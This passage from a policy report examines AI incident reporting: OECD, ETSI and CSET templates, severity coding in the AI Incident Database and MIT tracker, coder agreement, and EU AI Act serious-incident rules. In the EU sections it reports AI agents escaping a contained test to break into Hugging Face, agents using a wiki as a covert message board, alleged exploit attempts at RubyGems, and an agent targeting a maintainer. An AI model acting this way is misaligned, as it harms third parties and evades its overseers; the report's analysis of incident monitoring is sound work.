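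Separating observation from explanation lets the observations, which are the most reliable part of a report, stay unchanged when the explanation is revised. If an investigation later shows that the Replit agent had permissions it should never have had, only the stated cause of the deletion needs correcting. Because stated causes can change, statistics on them should use final reports only, but the OECD's format has no field that distinguishes an early report from a final one. The OECD plans to let people add to existing reports in its monitor, which would allow corrections there but not necessarily in other databases that use the same criteria.

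Some causes will be missing from any form, because the reporter lacks the evidence or has a reason to hide it. CSET therefore recommends an independent agency to investigate facts that are unclear at the time of reporting.

### One system or several

Many AI products combine systems from different companies. A coding agent may run on another company's language model and act through a separate database service. If the agent wrongly deletes data, the fault may be in the model's decision, the agent's permissions or the database's lack of safeguards.

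The OECD's format has one open field for the names and versions of all the systems involved. It also has a checkbox for interactions between AI systems, which a reporter can explain in a short answer. This is enough to flag the incident, but software can't easily tell which version number belongs to which system. ETSI uses the same structure.

Sidhu and colleagues instead repeat a block of ten fields for each system. The reporter marks the system as the main contributor or another contributor and gives its model name, version, use and safeguards. An analyst could then find every incident that involved a particular language model, even when the products that used it had different names.

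The repeated blocks give the reporter more work and can cause readers to overcount incidents. If 100 incidents each involve an agent and a model from different companies, a table by system will contain 200 entries, which readers might mistake for 200 incidents unless the table also gives the total number of incidents. Reporters may also lack the information the template requests. Lemkin could name Replit's agent, but a customer often cannot tell which model a product was running on the day of the incident. Sidhu and colleagues suggest asking for less information about secondary systems but do not specify which fields to drop.

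### Exposure

None of the three forms has a field for exposure. The closest is the OECD's optional criterion on breadth of deployment, which ETSI copies. The criterion has four main levels: a pilot project, narrow deployment in a company or city, broad deployment in a sector or country, and widespread deployment across several sectors or countries.

These levels are much too coarse to produce a rate. Suppose that two coding agents both have broad deployment:

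| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks run in a year | 10 million | 500,000 |
| Reported deletions | 20 | 5 |
| Deletions per million tasks | 2 | 10 |

Agent A has four times as many reports as Agent B, but Agent B deletes data five times as often per task. The OECD's field would have the same entry for both agents.

The July 2026 template includes the number of affected users and non-users, which measures the size of the harm, not the amount of use. CSET's frequency component covers how often a harm occurs, but calculating a rate would also require the number of uses. Garris's slides list the five categories of ISO/IEC 25870 but not its 36 elements, so it is unclear from the slides whether the draft covers exposure.

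An incident form is not the best place to collect exposure, meaning how much a system is used, because people fill it in only when something goes wrong. A system with a million uses and no incidents would never appear. Companies would have to report total use separately, perhaps every month, and analysts would then match those totals to incidents by product and version. The OECD makes the system's name and version optional, which may make incident rates harder to calculate than the missing exposure field does.

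### Evidence of use

ETSI copied the structure of the OECD's list, and ISO and IEC are turning the list into a standard. This reuse is the clearest sign of adoption and shows that standards bodies find the list useful, but it doesn't show whether reporters can fill it in consistently.

The specifications do not include evidence from completed reports. Perset and colleagues encourage national authorities to test the framework. They also describe the OECD's monitor as a place to test it once the monitor accepts submissions from the public. ETSI includes a sample directory that lists two of its own specifications and one repository, whose address contains the placeholder "[TBD]". Sidhu and colleagues describe their template as a starting point and do not report a trial.

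Researchers could run a basic trial cheaply by giving 50 incident descriptions to several independent reporters, asking them to complete each template, and measuring their agreement (kappa) on severity, harm type and cause. They could also record how long each form took and how often reporters left a field blank. The results would show which fields are worth making mandatory before national authorities build their systems around the templates.

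## Severity ratings in public incident databases

In public incident databases, editors, researchers or language models classify events after they are reported, usually from press articles. The person who reports an event rarely classifies it. The AI Incident Database (AIID) works this way, as does the AI Incident Tracker, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project that adds its own labels to AIID records. Because several coders can read the same articles, researchers can measure how often the coders agree.

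### From press article to database record

An editor first decides whether a submission describes an incident. Under the AI Incident Database's editorial guide, an incident must be a specific event that involves harm beyond "ordinary friction". The AI system must also pass a but-for test, meaning the harm would not have happened without it.

Most of the classification comes from outside the editorial team. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* names three schemes, each the responsibility of the people who contributed it:

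- CSETv1, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, describes the harm and the sector in which someone deployed the system.
- Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) describes what the system was for, which technology it used and how that technology failed.
- The MIT scheme records the risk domain, whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment.

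The schemes coexist because they record different information. For the Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, CSET's scheme would record transport as the sector, while GMF would record the technical failure that made the cars drive on. A regulator comparing sectors would need only the CSET record, while an engineer would mainly need the GMF one.

No scheme covers the whole database, mainly because coding by hand is slow. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted 214 incidents with CSET classifications and said CSET meant them to illustrate what annotation can do. MIT's project avoids most of the labour by using language models. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the project covers 1,600 incidents. That is far more than any hand-coded scheme covers, but new incidents are added to the database after each run of the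 models, and the MIT labels do not include the technical failure that GMF records.

### Classification in two steps

Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes how the tracker's software handles each incident:

1. A language model reads the raw reports, summarises the incident and lists the reported harms by category. It also assigns the risk domain, subdomain and cause.
2. In a separate request, the model receives only the structured list of harms and rates the severity of each category.

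The second step leaves out the articles because their commentary had contributed to wrong ratings. However, mistakes in the first step carry over to the second, which can't rate an injury that the first step missed. The software stores a short justification for every decision, so a reader can trace a strange rating back to its source. It also gives each incident a confidence rating based on whether the reports held enough information.

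The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now has 13 harm categories, each with five severity levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. The version that Mylius described had ten categories: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, civil rights, democratic norms and privacy. The tracker has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or can find out) and child sexual exploitation.

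*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed a June 2026 export of the tracker, which contained 1,498 incidents and used the original ten categories. Each category had separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm, so each incident had 30 ratings and the export had 44,940. For example, one 2018 incident that harmed airline passengers and crew was rated 4 for direct physical harm and 1 for direct harm from malicious content.

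Most ratings are at the bottom of the scale. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents (78%) are rated 1 and ten are rated 5. A rating of 1 ("negligible") includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so the 1,166 may combine small losses, no losses and losses the press didn't mention. The export also contains zeros, which Giudici and colleagues treat as no recorded harm, so an absence of harm can appear as either 0 or 1.

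### The boundaries between levels

The AI Incident Database also contains an older CSET severity scale, which defines its levels in words and uses a single rating for several kinds of harm.

| Level | Injury and death | Money, property, politics and civil liberties |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No criterion | Minor inconvenience or expense, easy to remedy |
| Minor | No criterion | Limited damage |
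| Moderate | Injuries but no deaths | Material effects on people's interests |
| Severe | Grave injury or death of a small number of people | Significant disruption on at least a regional or national scale |

Above these is Critical, for events that killed or nearly killed many people.

Coders can interpret words such as "limited", "material" and "significant" in many ways. The scale also gives very different events the same rating. A lending tool that wrongly refused thousands of people in one city would probably be rated Moderate, as would a robot that broke one worker's arm. Coders entered "unclear/unknown" for 16 incidents, compared with 12 rated Moderate and 6 rated Severe.

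The definitions from Minor upwards include harm that nearly occurred, so the robotaxi near miss in San Francisco could be rated Severe, the same as a fatal crash. The MIT scale rates the harm that resulted, so the same event would probably be Negligible for physical harm. A user who combined the two sets of ratings could find the same event near the top of one scale and near the bottom of the other.

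CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* left the severity and spread of harm for future versions of its framework. MIT's project took its original ten categories from CSET's taxonomy and added criteria it describes as quantifiable. Counts of deaths or dollar amounts make the boundaries between severity levels easier to apply, but they help less with harm to democratic norms. Mylius found that the model's ratings differed from human ratings more often in the qualitative categories.

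### How often coders agree

The most direct test of the tracker is a pilot study in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents from their reports, using the same instructions as the models. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a label for each rating. The project tested eight models against these labels.

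For severity, the study measured agreement between the two reviewers with a weighted kappa, in which a gap of three levels counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Kappa was only 0.31 for harm severity, which the study calls "fair", and 0.56 for the system's risk level under the EU's AI Act.

Kappa can be low even when coders usually give the same rating. If they agree on 90% of ratings but would agree on 85% by chance, unweighted kappa is only 0.33. This may explain part of the low score, because so many severity ratings are 1. That is not very reassuring, because the coders would then be agreeing mostly on which harms were absent, and users of the tracker care more about how bad the other harms were.

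Two larger studies cover other fields. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) hand-coded 1,331 incidents involving children, most of them from the OECD's monitor, and checked agreement on a random sample of 150. *Whose Risks Count?* used one language model to code incidents from three databases and a second to recode a tenth of them.

| Study | Coders | Field | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
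| MIT pilot | Two people | Harm severity | 0.31 |
| MIT pilot | Two people | EU AI Act risk level | 0.56 |
| *Safe by Benchmark* | People | Worst-case flag | 0.58 |
| *Safe by Benchmark* | People | Failure mode | 0.67 |
| *Safe by Benchmark* | People | Harm category | 0.73 |
| *Whose Risks Count?* | Two models | Deployer | 0.66–0.84 |
| *Whose Risks Count?* | Two models | Where the harm arose | 0.73–0.80 |
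| *Whose Risks Count?* | Two models | Who suffered the harm | 0.76–0.83 |
| *Whose Risks Count?* | Two models | Provider | 0.86–0.92 |
| *Whose Risks Count?* | Two models | Risk type | 0.88–0.90 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since the studies used different incidents and slightly different statistics. Still, coders agree much more on what kind of event occurred than on how bad it was or could have been. Of the fields in *Whose Risks Count?*, coders agreed least on which organisation deployed the system. The definition of a deployer is easy to misapply. For example, after hackers exploited Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts, the AIID listed the hackers as deployers alongside Meta.

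The first model in that study also reached a kappa of 0.92 against a human coder on 100 incidents, across all the labels, which is strong evidence for the coding as a whole. Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence because both come from Anthropic and may misread an article in the same way.

Severity ratings by models have less support. Mylius estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a model rating one or two points away from a human's. On a five-point scale, two points separate a moderate harm from a catastrophic one. Some differences were much larger, sometimes because press reports were sparse or inconsistent.

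In the MIT pilot, several models matched or exceeded the human baseline on severity without any changes to their instructions, but that baseline, 0.31, is low. The comparison is also uneven, because the models were scored on their agreement with the consensus, while the baseline is the reviewers' agreement with each other before any discussion. A reviewer's own agreement with the consensus would normally be higher than the baseline.

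The models did worst on the EU risk level, where four of the eight agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. The project then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five, Opus matched or exceeded the human baseline on every field. However, the project developed and tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to new ones. With only ten incidents, reclassifying one changes the rate of exact matches by ten percentage points. The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans a larger study and will hold back some human-reviewed incidents to check later versions.

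It also plans to reclassify the entire database with the updated model and instructions. An advantage of using models is that the same model can label incidents from both 2016 and 2026. But reclassification can suddenly change old totals, so each export needs the model's name and a version number for the instructions.

### Choosing the width of a category

Coders often agree more easily on broad categories than on narrow ones. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) compared a model's labels with a human's for passages about AI in British companies' annual reports. The overlap was 0.73 for broad types of mention, such as "risk" or "adoption", but 0.33 for ten categories of risk. Part of the gap arose because the model gave passages more labels than the human did, and the extra labels were often correct.

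Broad categories can also hide the difference a researcher is looking for, as *Whose Risks Count?* shows. The paper examines whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused. Language models assigned each incident one of 24 risk types from MIT's AI Risk Repository and used the same list to code the risk warnings that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

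For 1,901 incidents, at least one company involved had an annual filing in force beforehand and made another regular filing afterwards. An incident counted as missed if its risk type did not appear in the filings before or after it. In one missed case, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, listed no matching risk in its filings.

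The study then repeated the match with wider categories. It first accepted any risk type in the same domain, out of seven domains, and then any AI harm.

| Match | All incidents missed | System failures missed | Social system harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 risk types | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| 7 domains | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

Among the 169 incidents involving social system harms, the share counted as missed fell from 98% to 58% at the wider setting. Roughly 67 incidents were no longer counted as missed, although no filing had changed. This group covers damage to the information ecosystem, disinformation and surveillance, and the centralisation of power.

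This is because each domain combines one of these harms with others that companies do disclose. Harm to the information ecosystem shares a domain with false or misleading information, so a warning that a chatbot may give inaccurate answers would count as a warning about both. Likewise, disinformation shares a domain with cyberattacks and fraud. System failures were not grouped with harms that would raise their share, which stayed at 33%. The gap between the two groups therefore shrank from 65 percentage points to 25, and a reader who saw only the wider categories would greatly underestimate it.

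Categories can be too narrow. The repository also lists 1,725 individual risks, but companies rarely describe theirs in that much detail, so an incident could count as missed at that level even if the company had given a sensible general warning. When two models checked 94 matches made at the level of 24 types, each judged that the filing described the harm that occurred in 89 of them. Some of the failures came from a category that was still too broad: "Lack of robustness" matched poor performance by Tesla's factory robots to a warning about its cars.

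A useful category is therefore narrow enough to separate harms that need different responses and wide enough for both sources to describe. Databases should store the narrower code where coders can apply it reliably, because software can later merge 24 types into seven, but splitting seven into 24 requires someone to reread the records. Publishing the result at two widths, as this study did, shows readers how much it depends on the width chosen.

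### Press selection

Severity ratings cover only the events that reach the database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* explains that databases built from news favour acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent chronic or diffuse harm. The MIT tracker rates single incidents, so it also leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as job losses from automation.

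Suppose AI systems cause ten deaths and 100,000 minor errors in a year, and the press covers every death but only one error in 1,000. The database would list ten deaths and 100 errors. Deaths would make up 9% of its records but only 0.01% of actual events, even if every severity rating were correct.

Changes in which incidents get reported can also create a trend in severity ratings. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that harm from toxic and malicious content has become more severe over seven years, with fewer Negligible ratings each year. The harm may have grown worse, or journalists may have lost interest in minor cases as they became common.

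Incident databases also tend to date harms too late. *Whose Risks Count?* found that the database's date was a median of 117 days after the harm began, among incidents where it could establish both dates. For a quarter of these incidents, the delay was at least 485 days, long enough to put the harm in the wrong year.

### Counts without exposure

Severity ratings do not measure how much people used a system. Analysts using the monitoring framework try to estimate this from other sources. They start with a precise question of the form "Among [subjects] that [opportunity], how many [risk events] per [time]?" and then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods. If harm triples while use quadruples, harm per use has fallen by 25%. Analysts do not classify the trend when the plausible range for an estimate spans more than two orders of magnitude.

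If the press covers the same share of events in both periods, that share cancels out when we compare growth in this way, even if nobody knows what it is. But coverage often changes.

The framework's case study estimates the number of conversations in which an AI chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when US users sought support. A language-model search of the AIID found two matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations behind them rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. The 2025 incidents comprised six individual cases, three safety tests and three composites, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about numbers of its users. A change in the kind of source can therefore raise the estimated harm by a factor of thousands, and no severity scale would show that.

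### Injury and discrimination on one scale

Even with complete data, severity ratings for different kinds of harm would be hard to compare. Mylius states that the tracker does not treat the same level as equivalent across categories. A 4 for physical harm and a 4 for differential treatment are each high within their own category, but their sum is no more meaningful than the sum of two "Mediums" in a risk matrix. Converting one into the other requires a value judgement about how many unfair job rejections are as bad as one serious injury, which coders cannot settle by reading the articles more carefully.

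Giudici and colleagues point out that the ratings are ordinal, meaning that they rank incidents by severity without measuring the differences between them. Even within one category, the step from 4 to 5 may be far larger than the step from 1 to 2, so an average severity of 2.5 is hard to interpret.

They propose to avoid averages by measuring how unevenly the incidents in each category are spread across the five levels. On their main index, a category in which every incident had the same rating would score 0.4619, whether that rating was 1 or 5. Environmental harm ranks first, with 0.4612, because nearly all its ratings are the lowest possible. The tracker had found only one incident with direct environmental damage above Negligible.

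Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index value does not indicate greater severity or importance, but they suggest that the index could help identify categories for closer attention. Malicious content ranks last on the index, although it ranks first on the paper's measure of direct severity. For setting priorities, a plain count of incidents at levels 4 and 5 in each category would be easier to interpret correctly.

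## Serious incident reports under the EU AI Act

Editors of a public database can take months to rate an event. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company has days, because the kind of harm determines when its report is due. The Act reserves the term "serious incident" for an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to someone's health
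- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The robotaxi's near miss in San Francisco would not qualify, because no harm followed.

### Two reporting duties

The Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. One, in Article 73 (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*), covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred.

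Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. Their providers report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) explains that these providers must track and document serious incidents and report them with possible corrective measures. A Code of Practice adds details for the companies that sign it, as OpenAI did in 2025.

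| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Provision | Article 73 | Article 55(1)(c) |
| Recipient | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | AI Office |
| Deadline in the Act | 2, 10 or 15 days | "Without undue delay" |
| Further detail | Commission guidance, in draft | Code of Practice |
| Commission template | Draft of September 2025 | Published in November 2025 |
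| Start of the duty | In practice, December 2027 at the earliest | August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |

Under the 2026 Omnibus, an amending law, providers send some reports on high-risk systems to the AI Office instead of to a national authority. A company that makes a hiring tool reports to a national authority if it built the tool on another company's model, but to the AI Office if it also developed the model. The AI Office then informs the authority in the provider's country. A national total of reports could therefore fall if more model developers sold their own tools, even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

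Article 73 also leaves the reporting of most harm from AI medical devices to the EU's medical device rules. Under the AI Act, makers of these devices report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. A count of deaths from Article 73 reports would therefore omit patients whose deaths involved a faulty AI diagnostic tool.

### Deadlines and follow-up reports

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives the deadlines for general-purpose models, which closely follow those in Article 73.

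| Class of harm | Article 73 | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of EU law that protects individuals | 2 days | No separate class |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate class | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

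The deadlines make more sense as a way to contain harm than as a ranking of its severity, since a provider has five times as long to report a death as an infrastructure failure. A failing water or power system can endanger many more people within hours, so the authority needs to hear about it sooner. A provider reporting property damage has time to investigate before it files a report.

The reporting deadlines in Article 73 are all outer limits. The provider must report immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link.

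A provider may submit an incomplete first report under Article 73 and complete it later, but the article sets no deadline for the complete version. The schedule for general-purpose models is stricter, requiring an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that. If a provider reports a death on day 10 and resolves the incident on day 100, updates are due on days 38, 66 and 94, and the final report is due by day 160.

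According to act legal, the template lacks a clear field for the report's status (initial, intermediate or final), which the firm would expect in a template for staged reports. Staged reporting can produce several reports on one incident, and providers may also group similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest, so the number of reports can differ from the number of incidents.

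Article 73 does not list the fields of a report. DLA Piper (2025) describes the draft template as a way to ensure that providers record the correct minimum information. Sidhu and colleagues noted that reporters give a likely cause at first and the root cause in the final report. Like the OECD's and ETSI's templates, Article 73 requires no measure of exposure.

After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. This rule may matter more for AI than for machinery, because a developer can replace a faulty model within hours and leave investigators without the original to test.

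### When Article 73 applies

Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that this date still holds for provisions the Omnibus did not postpone. The postponed provisions are in another chapter of the Act, but they include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, that chapter will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Slovenian regulator, AKOS, confirms the 2027 date on its page *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

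Another clause of the Omnibus exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Even if Article 73 is formally in force before December 2027, providers therefore probably have nothing to report under it until then. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside the rules as long as its design did not change significantly, while an identical tool launched a month later would be covered from the start. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

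The guidance on Article 73 is also late, as the Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published drafts of the guidance and a reporting template on 26 September 2025, with comments due by 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus, available from the Council of the EU, listed the guidance as in preparation. The Future of Privacy Forum updated its timeline after the Omnibus was published on 24 July 2026, and wrote that the final guidance had not yet appeared.

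### Choosing a deadline before the facts are known

Suppose an AI system that balances the load on a power grid fails, and a town loses electricity. If the disruption is serious and irreversible, the provider has two days to report it. If the power returns but a patient who relied on a ventilator at home has died, the provider has 10 days. If the only result is serious damage to a factory, it has 15 days. On the evening of the failure, the provider may not know which of these outcomes has occurred, or whether the software or a human operator was the cause.

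Providers may submit an incomplete first report, so a cautious provider would file within two days and correct the report later. This helps the authority but distorts the statistics. If ten providers did this and only two of the disruptions proved irreversible, the first reports would show ten incidents in the most urgent class and the final reports would show two.

The draft guidance adds tests that take even longer to apply. Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the seriousness of harm to property depends partly on whether the damage is permanent. For environmental harm, the draft refers to EU directives that presume irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems. Providers will often have to predict these effects because 15 days is too short to observe them.

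The start of the deadline is also uncertain. Article 73 counts from the day the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the serious incident. According to Taylor Wessing, the deadlines begin once the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. On that reading, a company that found the link on day 3 would have to report by day 18, while one that took 40 days to find it would have until day 55. The duty to investigate without delay does not prevent this, because it applies only after the report. US crash reporting avoids the problem because its deadline starts with notice of the crash.

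### OpenAI's reports to the AI Office

After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Whether the law required the report is disputed.

The Act does not apply to research, testing and development of models before they reach the market. Because the intrusion began in an internal test, Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably falls outside the reporting rules. However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are debating how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems.

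The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. That considerably weakens the case for the exemption, at least for that model. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also hold that the incident was reportable, but warn that future ones may not be. The reporting duty would be harder to apply to an escape that involved only unreleased models.

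The intrusion also did not clearly cause any of the four harms in the Act's definition, although compromised servers arguably amount to serious harm to property. The five-day class for cybersecurity breaches fits better if it covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. A duty to report is therefore plausible but unsettled.

OpenAI's decision to file a report does not settle whether it was required to. As Hennis notes, signatories to the Code of Practice recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", so a company in doubt can report without conceding that it had to.

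Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported a second incident. Between May and July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for software developers as a message board. On 7 September, ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) quoted Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, as confirming that OpenAI had sent an incident report. Hennis also took this to be a report about the wiki, and argued that OpenAI had filed when it might not have needed to. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident, and inferred that the company might be reading the duty narrowly. Regnier's quoted confirmation does not name the incident, and he declined to say when the report arrived, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI is reporting more or less than the law requires.

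In a third case, independent researchers alleged that OpenAI agents had tried to exploit a vulnerability at RubyGems, an online software registry. OpenAI said it could not confirm the allegation. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

The AI Office can also ask companies for information. Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of security incidents during their cyber tests. By 1 September, the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, according to ABC Color. Such requests can fill gaps in what companies report, but only after someone has told the Commission what to ask about.

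### Incidents with several systems or no single event

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticizes the draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that an incident involves one system and one occurrence. It cites Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without explicit coordination. Each company could truthfully report that its own software had worked as designed.

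Harm can also build up over many small steps. In an attack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a state-linked group divided its work into tasks that looked innocuous, and Anthropic's model Claude carried them out without the full context. Fernández Ashman and colleagues argue that the attack would not clearly be reportable under the draft, because the harm came from the combined tasks rather than a single event.

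Such cases are hard to count. ABC Color reports that researchers investigating the German wiki attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents. An authority could record this as one incident, as 3,103 (one per agent) or as 14,666 (one per edit).

The objection is stronger against the draft guidance than against the Act. A serious incident includes harm that a system causes "indirectly", which can include harm with several causes. But each provider has a separate duty to report and sees only its own logs. Grouping similar incidents in one report helps when one company's product fails repeatedly, but not when three companies' products fail together. Fernández Ashman and colleagues also criticise the lack of a structured way for users, researchers and whistleblowers to report incidents. Outsiders may be the only people who see the whole pattern, as they were in the wiki and RubyGems cases.

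### An eight-step test for escalation

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether reporting criteria catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They built a sequence of questions for deciding whether an incident needs an international response:

1. Was AI a causal factor, and how confident is that judgement?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
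3. Did a model assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone extract its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or did the developer lose control? If so, escalate at once, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones within a set period? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic (level 4 or 5)?
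6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The result for each incident is "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer support) or "discard". Gomez and colleagues applied the sequence to ten incidents, then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

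| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored cyber-espionage; mass production of sexualised deepfakes; psychological harm from chatbots; two Russian influence operations |
| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot; military targeting; an alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

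The sequence handled sudden, severe incidents with a clear cause better than diffuse harm. Gomez and colleagues write that the deepfakes and the psychological harm triggered escalation at the severity step, once step 4 had grouped the individual cases. But they also write that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm when they used the scale's numerical descriptions. The two escalations therefore depended on the assessors' judgement more than the flowchart suggests.

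Unknown causes also remain a problem. The ricin plot could have involved a weapon of the kind listed in step 3, but nobody had confirmed that AI played a role, so the result was "discard". The team that designed the framework also tested it, using only ten incidents, and acknowledges that other assessors might decide differently.

### Four patterns that hide incidents

Gomez and colleagues use these tests and a review of current rules to identify four design patterns that lead to missed incidents. One is requiring reports only after harm is confirmed, even when the danger comes earlier. For example, a developer may see that someone has stolen a model's weights but never learn what the thief does with them. International health rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox. The criticism applies fully to Article 73, but less to the rules for general-purpose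 models, which require developers to report the theft of weights within five days.

Another pattern is judging each incident separately. At its peak, the image generator of the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues suggest that one image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, while the whole episode might rate 4 or 5. The EU's digital resilience rules for finance (DORA) already require firms to combine technical incidents that share a root cause.

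Developers also cannot test some legal thresholds with the data they have. To detect a breach of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", a company would have to list the obligations, decide what counts as a breach of each one and find signs of a breach in its own logs. DORA instead uses measurable limits, such as more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption or more than €100,000 in losses.

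The last pattern is treating a continuing condition as an event. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This condition has no start or end date, so there is no day from which to count a 15-day deadline. If the condition itself triggered a report, the duty to report would never end.

Gomez and colleagues propose to monitor such conditions against a baseline and report abnormal changes, much as banks do with fraud losses. Companies would first have to agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously and set tolerances. If the number of users doubled and the share at risk stayed at 0.07%, the number of people at risk would rise to a million. If the share doubled among the same number of users, the total would be the same, but the cause would more likely lie in the product or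 in who was using it. The AI Office could distinguish these cases only if the company reported both exposure (the number of users) and the share at risk.

### The case for narrow triggers

Every addition to the list of reportable events creates more work for providers, and that work is most disruptive in the first days after an incident. The engineers who can explain a failure are usually the ones trying to stop it, and a two-day deadline takes some of them away from that work. Duplicate reports also waste time. To reduce them, Article 73 limits what providers with equivalent duties under other EU laws must report under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental-rights obligations.

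Authorities also have limited time, since Article 73 requires a market surveillance authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. If near misses were 300 times as common as harm, the upper estimate that Wei and Heim cite, an authority with ten serious incidents a month could also face 3,000 near misses. Some countries are barely ready to handle the serious incidents alone. The Future of Privacy Forum found that several member states had yet to appoint the authorities that would supervise certain AI systems.

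Companies also need to know in advance what they must report, especially since a provider of a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. DLA Piper notes broad industry criticism of undefined or vague terms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. This is a good argument for precise triggers, but they need not be narrow. DORA's thresholds are easier to check than "serious harm to property" and would also catch many more events.

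Objections about burden and volume are strongest against urgent, individual reports on minor events, and weaker against periodic totals. Hennis points out that near misses are not mentioned in the AI Act but appear three times in the Code of Practice, which requires signatories to consider them when identifying risks and when deciding whether to revise their safety frameworks and model reports. A company that follows the Code should therefore already have some record of its near misses. A quarterly count, reported alongside the amount of use, would add little work and leave the two-day channel free for emergencies.

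## Frontier AI incident filings in the United States

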